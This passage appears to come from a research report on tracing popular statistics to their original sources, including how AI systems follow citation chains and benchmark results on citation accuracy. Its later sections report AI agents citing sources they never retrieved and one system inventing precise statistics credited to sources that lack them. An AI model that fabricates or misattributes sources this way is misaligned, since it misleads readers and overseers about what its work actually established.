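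Because Luckey had shown his method, Sender and colleagues could repeat it with better data. His figure for the density of bacteria was about right, but it applies only to the colon, which holds about 0.4 litres. The rest of the gut has far fewer bacteria. For a typical young man, they estimated 38 trillion bacteria and 30 trillion human cells, most of them red blood cells. The ratio of bacteria to human cells was therefore about 1.3 to one, with an uncertainty of 25%. For a typical woman, who has less blood, it was 2.2 to one.

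The old ratio of ten bacteria to one human cell is roughly correct if red blood cells are excluded, as some people may prefer because they have no nucleus. They make up about nine-tenths of human cells. This doesn't vindicate Savage, who didn't exclude them, but somebody could cite him today for a correct claim that his calculation doesn't support.

This correction has had some success. BioNumbers, Harvard's database of biological numbers, marks the old value as outdated and gives 1.3 in its entry *Ratio between number of microbial cells and number of animal cells*. It probably helped that the correction gave people a new number to use. But some people still believe the old value, and *All That Glitters Ain't Gold*, a review from September 2025, lists it among the myths about gut bacteria.

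### 70% of change programmes

The claim that 70% of organisational change programmes fail is popular with consultants. It probably goes back to a 1993 book by Michael Hammer and James Champy about reengineering, which means redesigning from scratch how a company works. They gave an "unscientific estimate" that as many as 50 to 70% of organisations that tried it did not get the dramatic results they had intended. According to Lean Blog's *Do 90% of Lean Transformations Really Fail?* (2026), peer-reviewed articles were presenting 70% as an established finding within a year or two. In a 1995 book, Hammer protested that reengineering has "no inherent success or failure rate".

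In 2000 two Harvard professors, Michael Beer and Nitin Nohria, called it a "brutal fact" that about 70% of all change initiatives fail. By then the claim covered every kind of change, and falling short of dramatic results counted as failure. They cited no source, so the link to Hammer and Champy is a guess. The book of conference papers they published that year didn't contain the evidence either, though readers may have assumed it did. In one chapter, Beer wrote of the "paucity of knowledge" about change.

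In *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?* (2011), Mark Hughes of the University of Brighton examined five well-known publications that gave the 70% figure and concluded that there was no valid and reliable evidence for it. Earlier that year, the same journal had published Burnes and Jackson's *Success and failure in organizational change*, whose abstract refers to "substantial evidence" for the figure.

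Then other scholars began citing Hughes for the claim he had rejected. In 2021 the journal *Human Relations* published a special issue on failed change. The guest editors had cited Beer and Nohria in their call for papers for the idea that large changes tend to fail, but in their editorial they cited Hughes's 2011 paper instead, four times. Hughes (2022), in *Reflections*, reprints two of the passages, one of which cites only his paper for the statement that most change initiatives fail in some way. He asked for a correction. The journal refused, saying that a paper is always open to several interpretations.

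Hughes had unsuccessfully submitted an article to that issue, so he isn't neutral, but the passages he reprints support his account. Another article in the same issue described his paper correctly. Anyone who follows the editors' citation will find a peer-reviewed paper with "70 per cent" and "fail" in its title, and will have to read past the title to learn that the paper argues against the claim.

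### 95% of company AI pilots

In August 2025 a figure about AI spread within days. On 18 August Estrada (2025) reported in the headline of *MIT report*, an article for *Fortune*, that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. A pilot is a small trial that a company runs before adopting a tool more widely. The MIT report behind the figure was hard to get when the story appeared. Sanders, in *Why to be Skeptical of the MIT Report Headlines*, recalls filling in a request form and hearing nothing, while academics were still asking for copies days later. Many of the people who repeated the number that week could have read only the secondary source. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) collected some of the headlines, including one in *Forbes* that changed "pilots" to "enterprise AI".

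The report was *The GenAI Divide*, by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) of MIT's Project NANDA. They reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences. The 95% figure appears to come from a chart showing that 60% of organisations had investigated a custom or task-specific AI tool, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had successfully implemented one.

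As 80,000 Hours pointed out, these figures are shares of all the organisations surveyed. Out of every 100, 40 never looked into a custom tool, and another 40 looked into one but didn't run a pilot. The headline figure includes all 80 as failed pilots. Of the 20 that did run a pilot, 5 (25%) succeeded. The same chart shows that 50% of organisations had piloted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and 40% had implemented them.

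The journalists weren't the only ones to blame, because Challapally and colleagues used the figure for several different things.

| Place in the report | What the 5% or 95% refers to |
|---|---|
| First sentence of the summary | 95% of organisations get no return |
| Later in the same paragraph | 5% of "integrated AI pilots" produce millions in value |
| Next paragraph | 5% of organisations got a custom or vendor-sold system into production |
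| Section on pilots | 5% of custom tools reach production |
| List of myths | 5% of large companies have AI built into their work at scale |

*Fortune*'s headline is close to the second row, and someone who checked it against that sentence alone would have found it supported. But the next paragraph of the summary gives the same 60%, 20% and 5% as the chart, which reveals the problem.

The definition of success also varies. In the note under the chart, a tool counts as successful if users or executives "remarked" that it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. Marketing AI Institute quotes a stricter definition from the report, which requires measurable targets and a return measured at six months. The research ran only from January to June 2025, so many recent pilots couldn't have met the stricter definition yet.

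It is also unclear how many organisations the 5% represents. If the chart covers the 52 organisations whose staff gave interviews, 5% is two or three organisations. Challapally and colleagues warn that the figures come from individual interviews and are only "directionally accurate", and that sample sizes vary. The headlines Futuriom collected include none of these warnings.

### What the tracing required

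Much of what people learned came from putting documents in order by date. This showed that the biodiversity figure was circulating six years before the World Bank report that made it respectable, and that the 1995 IBM reference was implausible. A system that can search text should be able to do this too, if the pages have reliable dates.

Tables, charts and footnotes are harder. The numbers needed to recover the denominator of the 95% are in the report's summary, so a system that reads only text could find them. But the share of organisations that had piloted general-purpose tools is in the chart, not the summary. Text extracted from that PDF lists six percentages in a row and then the labels, without showing which number belongs to which label. A system that can also view the page as an image has a better chance of matching them. Jon Greenberg had to check all the tables to establish that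 the poverty figure had no data behind it.

Some of the evidence was never in searchable form. IBM's course notes, for example, may survive only in someone's home. A person can look for them by writing to former employees or visiting an archive, although nobody has found them yet. A system limited to searchable text can't do either, and can report at most that the notes aren't online.

An AI system also can't ask anyone. Inge Kaul gave her explanation and Robert Johnston gave his verdict only because people contacted them. Both are now on PolitiFact's website, so an AI system can find them in seconds. Famous zombie statistics are therefore easier for AI systems to trace than they were for the people who first traced them, and performance on them is a poor guide to how a system would do with a figure that nobody has investigated.

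Marcoux and Sender's team also needed to know their subjects to see what a number implied or which step of a calculation was weak. These checks don't require paper archives or telephone calls, so a system with only text could in principle do them.

The last skill is concluding that a figure has no source, which makes it unsupported but not necessarily false. Measurements contradict the poverty figure and the bacteria ratio, so a tracer can call them wrong, at least as people usually state them. Hughes found no good evidence that 70% of change programmes fail, and the real share could be lower, higher or, by luck, 70%.

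## How does an AI system follow a chain of citations?

The people who traced famous statistics by hand mostly opened a document, found the number, looked for a credited source, and repeated these steps with that source. A program can do the same and keep a complete record of the documents it visited. The procedure is easy to write down, but the program tends to fail at the several steps that require it to interpret what somebody wrote.

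### The procedure

The AI system first states the claim precisely. "60%" alone matches millions of pages, so the statement also needs details such as what the number counts, where and when. The system then searches for documents that make the claim, including old ones, because an early document may cite a source that later ones omit.

In each document, the AI system finds the passage with the figure and extracts the credit, which might be a footnote, a link or a phrase such as "according to". It works out exactly which document the credit refers to, opens that document, and checks whether it supports the passage and whether the figure originated there. If the figure didn't originate there, the system repeats these steps from the new document.

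The system records the citations it follows as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a document, and each arrow is one hop, from a document to a source it credits for the figure.

```
graph, visited, path, notes = empty

trace(claim, article):
    for doc in [article] + search(claim):
        follow(doc, claim)
    return graph, notes

follow(doc, claim):
    text = open(doc)
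    if text is unavailable:
        note(doc, "could not open"); return
    passage = statement in text closest to claim
    if there is none:
        note(doc, "claim not found"); return
    note(doc, differences between passage and claim)

    if doc in path:    note(doc, "loop"); return
    if doc in visited: return
    add doc to visited and to path

    if text shows how its authors produced the figure:
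        note(doc, "possible origin")
    credits = sources that text credits for passage
    if no credits and not a possible origin:
        note(doc, "no source given")
    for credit in credits:
        source = resolve(credit)
        if there is none:
            note(doc, "unresolved credit")
        else:
            add arrow doc -> source to graph
            follow(source, passage)
    remove doc from path
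```

The program keeps two lists because it can meet a document twice without the citations being circular, as when two reports cite the same survey. The `visited` list contains every document the program has already examined, so that it doesn't examine them again. The `path` list contains only the documents that lead from the starting point to the current one. If the next source is already on the `path` list, the citations are circular.

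The program looks for the statement closest to the claim, because an exact search for the number would miss a source that gives a different number. At each step, it compares a document with the one that cited it to find where the claim changed. It should also compare the original source with the claim it started from, since several small changes can add up to a large one.

A document may contain hundreds of figures, each with its own source. If a report takes one number from a web page and the page takes a different number from the report, that isn't a loop. A more careful program would therefore make each point in the graph a claim rather than a whole document. *AskChem* (2026) describes a database built this way from 2.4 million claims in chemistry papers. Each claim comes with a quotation and an identifier for its paper, and the arrows between claims have labels such as "derives from"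 and "contradicts". But there are only about 171,000 arrows, so at least 85% of the claims have none, and a tracer who started from one of those would have nothing to follow.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a 2026 newspaper article states that 60% of small charities close within five years and cites a web page. The web page cites two reports. Report A cites the web page, and Report B cites a 2011 survey.

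```
article (2026) --> web page --> Report A --> web page       [loop]
                      |
                      +-------> Report B --> survey (2011)  [possible origin]
```

| Document | What it states | What the tracer notes |
|---|---|---|
| Article | 60% of small charities close within five years | Credits the web page |
| Web page | The same | Credits Reports A and B |
| Report A | The same | Credits the web page, which is already on the path |
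| Report B | The same | Credits the 2011 survey |
| Survey | 60% of 212 charities in one region expected to close within five years | Describes its own method, but makes a different claim |

The number is the same in every row, but its meaning changes once, between the survey and Report B. In the survey, about 127 charities in one region said what they expected to happen. Report B presented their expectations as a fact about small charities in general.

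A correct final answer would be that the 60% comes from a 2011 survey of 212 charities in one region, and is the share that expected to close within five years. The survey didn't measure how many closed. Report A adds no evidence, because it relies on the web page that cites Report A. None of the five documents supports the article's claim, although the claim could still be true. To check it, someone could look for a register of when charities open and close.

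A program that stopped at the loop would miss the survey and wrongly report that the figure has no source. A program that only matched numbers would make a worse mistake. It would find 60% in the survey and report that the claim was confirmed, which would give readers a real survey to cite for something it didn't find.

Since Report A and the web page cite each other, somebody probably edited the web page after Report A came out. An archived copy from before then might credit a different source, so a thorough tracer would look for one.

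### Finding the credit

A program can find most citations in a scientific paper by looking for numbers in brackets, but journalists usually credit their sources in ordinary sentences. Vincent, Shi and Fang (2026), in *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, tested how well 13 models could find these credits. The researchers trained students at Santa Clara University to mark statements that reporters had taken from a source, and the students marked 645 in 43 news articles. The models had to find the same statements and give each source's type, name and title, along with the reporter's explanation for including that source.

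Gemini 2.5 Pro found the most statements, 83.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the fewest, 61.8%. Every model got the type of source right at least 88% of the time and its name right about 80% to 90% of the time. These scores are mostly higher than the percentages of statements found, so they apparently cover only the statements that a model had found. If so, no model both found the statement and named its source correctly for much more than two-thirds of the total.

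The explanations were hardest, with scores from 27.9% to 56.2%. A tracer can often manage without them, but they sometimes show whether a source has first-hand knowledge.

The examples suggest that statistics may be easier to attribute than the average statement. One article credited the Sentencing Project, an organisation that studies the issue, for the figure of 4.6 million Americans who can't vote because of felony convictions. The sentence contained "according to", and both of the models shown for that example copied it exactly. But GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 all missed a sentence beginning "Several of them said". Writers sometimes credit numbers that vaguely, and a program that misses the credit will wrongly conclude that the document gives no source.

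Only 71 of the 645 statements (11%) came from documents, and most of the rest came from people, so the benchmark provides little evidence about footnotes or links. Vincent and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier with their reasoning switched off, so current models may well do better.

Even a clear citation can be ambiguous, because it may apply to only part of its sentence. *CiteGuard* (2025), which presents an agent for checking citations, warns the model about this in its instructions. Its example is a sentence about applying a training method to ResNet, a type of image-recognition network, with a citation at the end that is most likely for ResNet alone. Similarly, a citation after "60% of charities close, mostly for lack of funds" might support only the part about funds.

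### Turning a credit into a document

The credit to the Sentencing Project names only an organisation, so the tracer still has to find which of its publications contains the 4.6 million figure. A link to an organisation's home page causes the same problem. The tracer can search the site for the number, ignore anything published after the article, and look at archived copies if the page has moved. If several publications contain the number, the tracer should follow all of them.

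A phrase like "studies show" gives an AI system much less to work with. Researchers have turned this problem into a competition, CheckThat!, in which programs have to find the scientific paper that a social media post mentions but doesn't link to. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which describes this year's tasks, gives the example of a post that credits only a "Stanford study". It explains that fact-checkers need the original paper to judge its quality and check whether the post reports it accurately.

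The 2025 competition used 15,967 pairs of posts and papers, according to *NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* (2025), and the papers came from a collection about coronaviruses. Programs returned a ranked list of papers and scored 1 if the right paper came first, one half if second, one third if third, and so on down to fifth place, with nothing for a lower position. Schofield, Tian and colleagues (2025) report in *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* that their program averaged 0.58, compared with 0.43 for a standard keyword search. A program that always put the right paper second would have scored 0.5. Their team finished 16th of 30.

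*AIRwaves at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes the second-place system, which used a common two-stage design. A fast model first compares the meaning of the post with that of every paper and selects the most similar ones. A slower model then processes the post together with each of those papers and reorders the list. Keyword search does poorly here because posts are short and rarely use the same words as the paper.

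For the 2026 competition, *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) prompts a model to compare the subject, method and results in a post with those in a paper, prioritizing specific numbers. The model becomes more confident if the post tags the journal or one of the paper's authors. These clues are sensible for tracing a statistic too, although a number that changed as people repeated it would mislead the model.

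The competition is easier than real tracing in one important way, because every post has a matching paper in the collection. A program that always returns its best guess does well in the competition, but it would also name an origin for a zombie statistic. A tracer therefore needs a minimum standard for a match and has to leave the credit unresolved if no document meets it.

An AI system also needs search to find the source that a credit refers to, because models are unreliable when they cite from memory. *MagTrace* (2026) compares three ways for an AI system to cite papers about magnetic materials and scores whether the papers exist, are eligible and support the claim. The score was 0.43 for a model without search, 0.81 with a single search and 0.87 for a full search agent. Without search, some citations led to no paper. Others led to real papers and would have passed a check that only confirmed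 the papers existed, but 17% of those with a readable abstract contradicted the claim, compared with 5% for the single search and 7% for the agent.

### Recording what the program opened

A different risk with search is that a program may cite a document it has never opened. For example, it may take a number from a page that cites a survey, then cite the survey itself. *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026) describes a small audit of 33 citations made by one AI agent. In 20 of them, the agent had not retrieved the source it named and had taken at least part of the claim from another document. This looks like a successful trace because the citation points to the original, but nobody has checked whether the original supports the claim.

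Retrieving a source doesn't guarantee that it supports the claim either. The agent had retrieved the sources for 12 of its citations. In the excerpts supplied, the reviewer found full support for six of these, partial support for one and none for five. With so few citations from one agent, the percentages mean little, but the audit's method is useful. For each citation, it records which document supplied the claim, which source the agent credited, whether the agent had retrieved that source, and how many hops lay between the two.

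A trace should record the same details for every arrow in its graph. PROV-O is a standard vocabulary for such records, and *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted. If publishers attached these records to their figures, tracers would have much less to reconstruct.

### Dates, editions and closed documents

Ordering documents by date works only if the dates are reliable. Many web pages have no date, and others show a new one after every edit. A search engine may also report the date it last crawled the page. An archived copy is more reliable because it proves that the text existed by a certain day, though the text may be much older. The tracer should also record when the data were collected, since a report from 2026 can contain a number from 2011.

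Two editions of a document may have the same title but contain different numbers. An annual report might revise last year's figure, or a summary might round it. *Traceable Scholarship* (2026), a paper about AI in the humanities, proposes that any claim that depends on a source should lead back to the original text, the edition and a stable location within it, such as a page. An AI system tracing a statistic needs the same three things. It should keep different editions separate, but treat identical copies of a report at different addresses as one document so that it can notice when the citations lead back to a report it has already checked.

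Sometimes the tracer can't read the source. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets readers click on a citation in an AI-written answer, see the supporting passage, and then open the sources that the passage cites. The researchers' program looked up these second sources automatically, and the researchers searched by hand for those it missed. They still obtained only 74.5% of them, and paywalls blocked some of the others. These were references in scientific papers, which usually give an author, a title and a year. A tracer would probably obtain a smaller share of the sources behind news articles and company reports.

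When an AI system can't open a document, it may still find an abstract, a preview or someone else's summary. It can use these to decide where to look next, but they rarely show how someone produced a number, so the system should still record the document as "could not open".

### Deciding whether a document is the origin

The same tool used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to decide whether each passage presented its own evidence or relied on another source, much as a system following citations must do at each step. A doctoral student then checked 113 passages. Kambhamettu and colleagues found that the model was fairly good at telling whether a passage supported a claim, but much less reliable at identifying where the evidence came from. Of the supporting passages it labelled first-hand, only 36.4% contained original data or results. Another 40% contained arguments, syntheses or interpretation, which can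 sometimes count as first-hand. Of the supporting passages it labelled second-hand, 46.8% referred to other sources.

The percentages are rough, because only one person checked the labels and the passages came from two questions. They still suggest that this step needs more than a single passage. An author describing somebody else's survey may write "60% expected to close", exactly as the people who ran it would. The program has to look elsewhere in the document for a questionnaire, a sample or a table of results, and check that they belong to this figure. The Japanese competition regulator's report did contain a survey, but the figure didn't come from it.

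### Systems that trace citations

*SurveyGen-I* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that writes surveys of scientific literature and replaces some secondary citations with the original papers. The program first collects passages relevant to the section it is writing, then scans them for citation markers, such as a number in brackets or a name and year. A language model judges whether each marker refers to the original source of an important idea or result. If so, the program looks the paper up in Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and adds the abstract to the material for the section. The abstract stays linked to the passage that cited it, to show the writing model how they relate.

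When Chen and colleagues switched tracing off, the average number of references fell from 286 to 225. The relevance score, which another language model assigned, fell from 4.86 to 4.57, and the consistency score didn't change. Nobody checked whether the traced papers were the original sources or whether they supported the sentences that cited them.

The program follows a chain of citations only one step back and reads only the abstract of the paper it reaches. If a passage gives a number and the abstract doesn't, the program may cite the original paper for a number it has seen only in the secondary source. That is acceptable for crediting the inventor of a method, the program's main purpose, but risky for a statistic.

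*Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that traces citations further back. Given a sentence in one paper that cites another, the method tries to determine whether the citation is valid. It collects the cited paper, then the papers that one cites, and so on for a fixed number of hops. At each hop it keeps the ten papers closest in meaning to the original sentence. A language model checks whether each stage faithfully represents the next, carrying its conclusions forward. It then gives an explanation, a score from 0 to 1 for how serious the miscitation is, and another for how confident it is.

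Using a language model to examine every citation would be slow, so Wu and colleagues train a smaller network to imitate its reasoning at each hop. The smaller network works directly on the citation graph. During training, the language model examines only the 20% of citations for which the network's predictions are least certain. Once trained, the network is about 100 times faster than using the language model to follow chains.

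The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the system rates a random miscitation as more suspicious than a random valid citation. Guessing would score 0.5. The system scored 0.96, 0.82 and 0.81 on three datasets, and beat the eight other methods they tried on all three. The 0.96 comes from a test of only 50 citations. In the dataset where the system scored 0.81, the researchers had created the bad citations by inserting references to authors' collaborators, to papers in the same journal and to papers from unrelated fields, none of which is much like a misquoted survey result.

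Following the chain improved the complete system's score slightly, from 0.93 to 0.96 on the small test and from 0.75 to 0.81 on the artificial one. The language model was also tested by itself with chains of different lengths.

| Hops the language model followed | Small test of real citations | Artificial miscitations |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.836 | 0.721 |
| Two | 0.854 | 0.768 |
| Three | 0.847 | 0.745 |
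| Four | 0.822 | 0.731 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the decline after two hops to noise in the longer chains. The way their program selects papers probably contributes. At each hop, it keeps papers similar to the original sentence, whether or not anyone credited them for the claim, and combines their texts, so more hops bring in more papers unrelated to the claim. A program that followed only the citations given for one figure might not get worse in the same way, but they didn't test one. Their program also covers only one step of the procedure, because it checks whether a citation is valid and doesn't identify the original source.

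### Knowing when to stop

An agent that chooses its own next step also has to decide when to stop searching. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,011 multiple-choice questions about computer science papers. The agent started with one paper and had to find the answer in one or two others by following references or searching titles and abstracts. On average, about 311 papers were within two hops of the starting paper, and the agent could read at most six sections.

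The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 89% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.3 codex got 94% right when the answer was in a single paper one hop away, but 78% when it was two hops away. Without any tools, GPT-5.3 codex got 49% of all the questions right, so prior knowledge and guessing account for a good deal of the accuracy scores.

Some models often stopped too early. On questions that needed two papers, GPT-5.3 codex sometimes failed to open both. In about a third of those failures, it opened one of the right papers and then answered without looking further. A system that traced a statistic this way would stop at the first page containing the number. Other models went on too long. On 28% of the questions, Gemini 3 Flash used up its text allowance before answering.

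All the models had difficulty recovering after reading the wrong paper. Each went directly from a paper without the answer to one that contained it at most about 7% of the time. After reading a paper without the answer, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually reasoned before doing anything else, while two of the weakest models answered immediately in over 60% of cases. Park and colleagues found that reasoning after reading was associated with higher accuracy, but they didn't show that it was the cause.

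Following references was more useful than searching by keyword. Without keyword search, GPT-5.3 codex's score fell only from 82.5% to 79.3%, and the two other models tested lost 3 and 10 points. But the questions were built from chains of references, so a path to the answer always existed, and every paper on it had readable text. Popular statistics often pass through pages with no reference list, where an agent would have to rely much more on search. They may also be more than two hops from their origin, and longer chains are harder even for newer models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol answered every two-hop question correctly but only 67% of five-hop questions.

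## Do AI systems with search reach the primary source?

Nobody has directly measured how often AI systems with search reach the primary source. Researchers have mostly tested whether the links in an answer lead to real pages and whether those pages support the sentences that cite them, which are both easier to check. Most links work, but the pages support the sentences much less reliably, and how often they do varies widely across models and studies. The largest study that bears on finding original sources, from early 2026, recorded how often chatbots cited the news story behind each question, which is only a rough substitute for measuring whether they reach a primary source.

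The numbers also come from older models. The studies below checked citations from commercial models no newer than GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. No known study reports citation results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the first two on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. Neither met the organisation's standard for employees, but that wasn't a test of citations.

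### Does the link exist?

The most thorough check of links is by Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), they requested every link in the answers that ten models and agents had given to DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions in English and Chinese. When a page failed to load, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a dead link as stale if it had an archived copy, because the page had once existed, and as invented if it didn't.

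Depending on the model, 5.4% to 18.5% of links failed to load, and 3.0% to 13.3% were invented. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented the smallest share and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent the largest. The figures for invented links are approximate, because a real page that vanished before the archive saved it counts as invented.

Rao and colleagues also gave expert-written questions from 32 fields to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Of the 168,021 links in the answers, 8.2% failed to load. For some models, the failure rate varied widely by subject; Claude's was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

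In the ten-model test, the two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the models with ordinary search. Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links, so the combined rate mostly reflects that agent and doesn't show that longer research leads to more invention. OpenAI's deep research agent invented only 3.5% of its links, a smaller share than any of the company's four search models in the test. About two-thirds of the agent's dead links were stale, while every dead link from those four models was invented. Someone tracing a figure can often still read a stale page in the archive.

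Models can remove most dead links from their answers by testing them. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that tests links and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The GPT-5.1 result is a little doubtful, since the same paper reports that 1.8% of the links in that model's final answers were invented, which is more than the 0.6% reported as dead. The program also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 of those in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

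Models that search a database of papers should be even less likely to invent citations. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) tested three open-weight models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, on unsolved biomedical questions and let them search ten biomedical databases. Of the 4,863 identifiers they cited, about 35 (0.7%) didn't exist. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because it treated temporary refusals from busy databases as missing records. A tracer can make the same mistake by reporting that a source doesn't exist when the site was only down.

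### Does the page support the sentence?

In one of Jeong's examples, a model asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had remained at about 91%. The percentage was roughly right, and the model named the correct trial in its text. But the identifier it gave belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine, an error that checking whether the article exists would not have caught.

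Jeong used a language model to compare 4,649 of the real citations with the title and abstract of the paper cited. It rated 37.4% as fully supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it. A second model rated 10.6% as not supporting it. In medical papers written by people, about 8% of citations contain major errors, so the agents may not be much worse, but that figure comes from human judges who used different criteria.

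The 37.4% probably understates how many papers contain the claim, since an abstract leaves out most of a paper's numbers. The share of citations with no support seems more reliable. It was 16.1% when a model judged 149 citations against the full text instead. Both figures mainly reflect DeepSeek-V4, which produced 72% of the citations.

Even the reference answers used to grade AI systems can cite papers that don't support their claims. When Jeong had a language model write some, nearly all the cited papers existed, but about 74% didn't support the claim. Grading systems against such answers would penalise them for finding better sources.

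Open web research is harder to get right. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in May 2026 on 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, which tests whether models can find obscure facts online. A program split the models' reports into sentences, opened the cited pages, and used a language model to judge whether each page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence's facts. The table shows eight of the models.

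| Model | Links that worked | Pages on topic | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

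GPT-5.4 had the most reliable links of these eight systems, but fewer than half of its claims matched the cited page. Newer versions weren't consistently better. Claude Sonnet improved from 51.8% in version 4.5 to 58.7% in version 4.6, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2.

The method may make the models look worse than they are. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not meant to support. The topic check used only 5,000 characters of each page, and the paper doesn't state whether the factual check had the same limit. If it did, a figure on page 40 of a report would have counted as missing. The differences between the models' scores are therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

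*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues) tested public search tools and deep research agents, as of 27 August 2025, on 303 questions. In GPT-5's deep research mode, 79.1% of citations supported the statement they accompanied, compared with 31.4% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search. Citation accuracy evidently depends on the product built around a model as well as on the model itself.

They also checked each statement against every source the system listed, because an answer can cite the wrong page even when the right one is in its list. For GPT-5's deep research mode, no listed source supported 12.5% of the relevant statements. For Perplexity's deep research mode, the figure was 97.5%, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that 58.0% of Perplexity's citations were accurate. A language model also made these judgements, and its agreement with people on 100 checks was only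 moderate (a correlation of 0.62), so the extreme results may be unreliable.

### More searching, weaker support

Following a figure back through several documents takes many searches, so it matters whether the cited pages still support a system's claims as it searches more. Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls (searches and other actions) two models could make. The table shows the share of claims that the cited pages supported.

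| Tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The links kept working and the pages stayed on topic throughout. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had too much material to keep straight. Another possibility is that a model that searches more writes a longer report with more specific claims, each of which is harder to support, and their test doesn't show which explanation is right.

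The 16.7% may also be a fluke. In the main test, the commercial models made between 73 and 211 calls, and GPT-5.4 still scored 47.7%, higher than its score here at any setting above two calls. Claude's decline is smaller, steadier and easier to believe.

A system tracing a single statistic may not have the same problem. These models were collecting many facts for a broad report, while a tracing system follows one figure and can compare each new document with the previous one.

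### Where the citations go wrong

A deep research agent is often several agents that pass text to each other, so a fact can go through a small citation chain before it reaches the reader. Searchers fetch pages and summarise them, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined where citations fail by running three open-source systems on 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench and comparing what each agent wrote with the material it had received. It then traced the errors in the final reports back to the agent that introduced them.

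| System | Mistakes when handling one page | Mistakes in researchers' notes | Errors in the final report that began with the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 3.8% | 70.8% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | 0.9% | 46.6% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 14.9% | 50.0% | 100% |

The systems were mostly reliable when an agent extracted or summarised text from one page, but much less reliable when it combined several pages. In AI-Q, the searcher made mistakes in 3.8% of its extracts from single pages, but in 62.0% of the sentences it wrote to summarise all the results of a search.

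The last column probably overstates the orchestrator's share of the errors, because Hirsch and colleagues worked backwards from the final report and stopped at the first agent that had made an error. If a researcher agent garbled a fact and the orchestrator then lost its citation, they attributed both errors to the orchestrator.

About 70% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were citation problems, such as missing or incomplete citations, and the rest were claims that the agent's material didn't support. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which a reader can't open. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small open model, repeatedly invented precise statistics and attached them to sources that didn't contain them, which looks to a reader exactly like a successful trace.

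Two small changes to AI-Q seemed to help. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation, and on 50 questions the share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.6%. Replacing the researchers' notes with extracts from the original pages raised it to 69.7%. The standard errors were 3 to 4 percentage points, so either gain could be partly chance. Still, using extracts fits the finding that the systems did best with one page at a time, and it gives the next agent the exact wording.

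The analysis left out tables. Research reports put many of their numbers in tables, as OpenAI's sample report did with the Japanese phone shares, so error rates for statistics could be quite different. The studies also overlap more than they appear to, because Rao, Onweller and Hirsch all took questions from DeepResearch Bench, which wasn't designed to test source tracing.

### Is the page the origin?

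A supported claim can still come from a secondary source. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how often AI systems reach the primary source, in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Each day for 14 days in February 2026, they used a language model to write multiple-choice questions about details in that day's stories from six regional BBC News services. They put the resulting 2,100 questions to six chatbots with web search and recorded which sources the chatbots cited.

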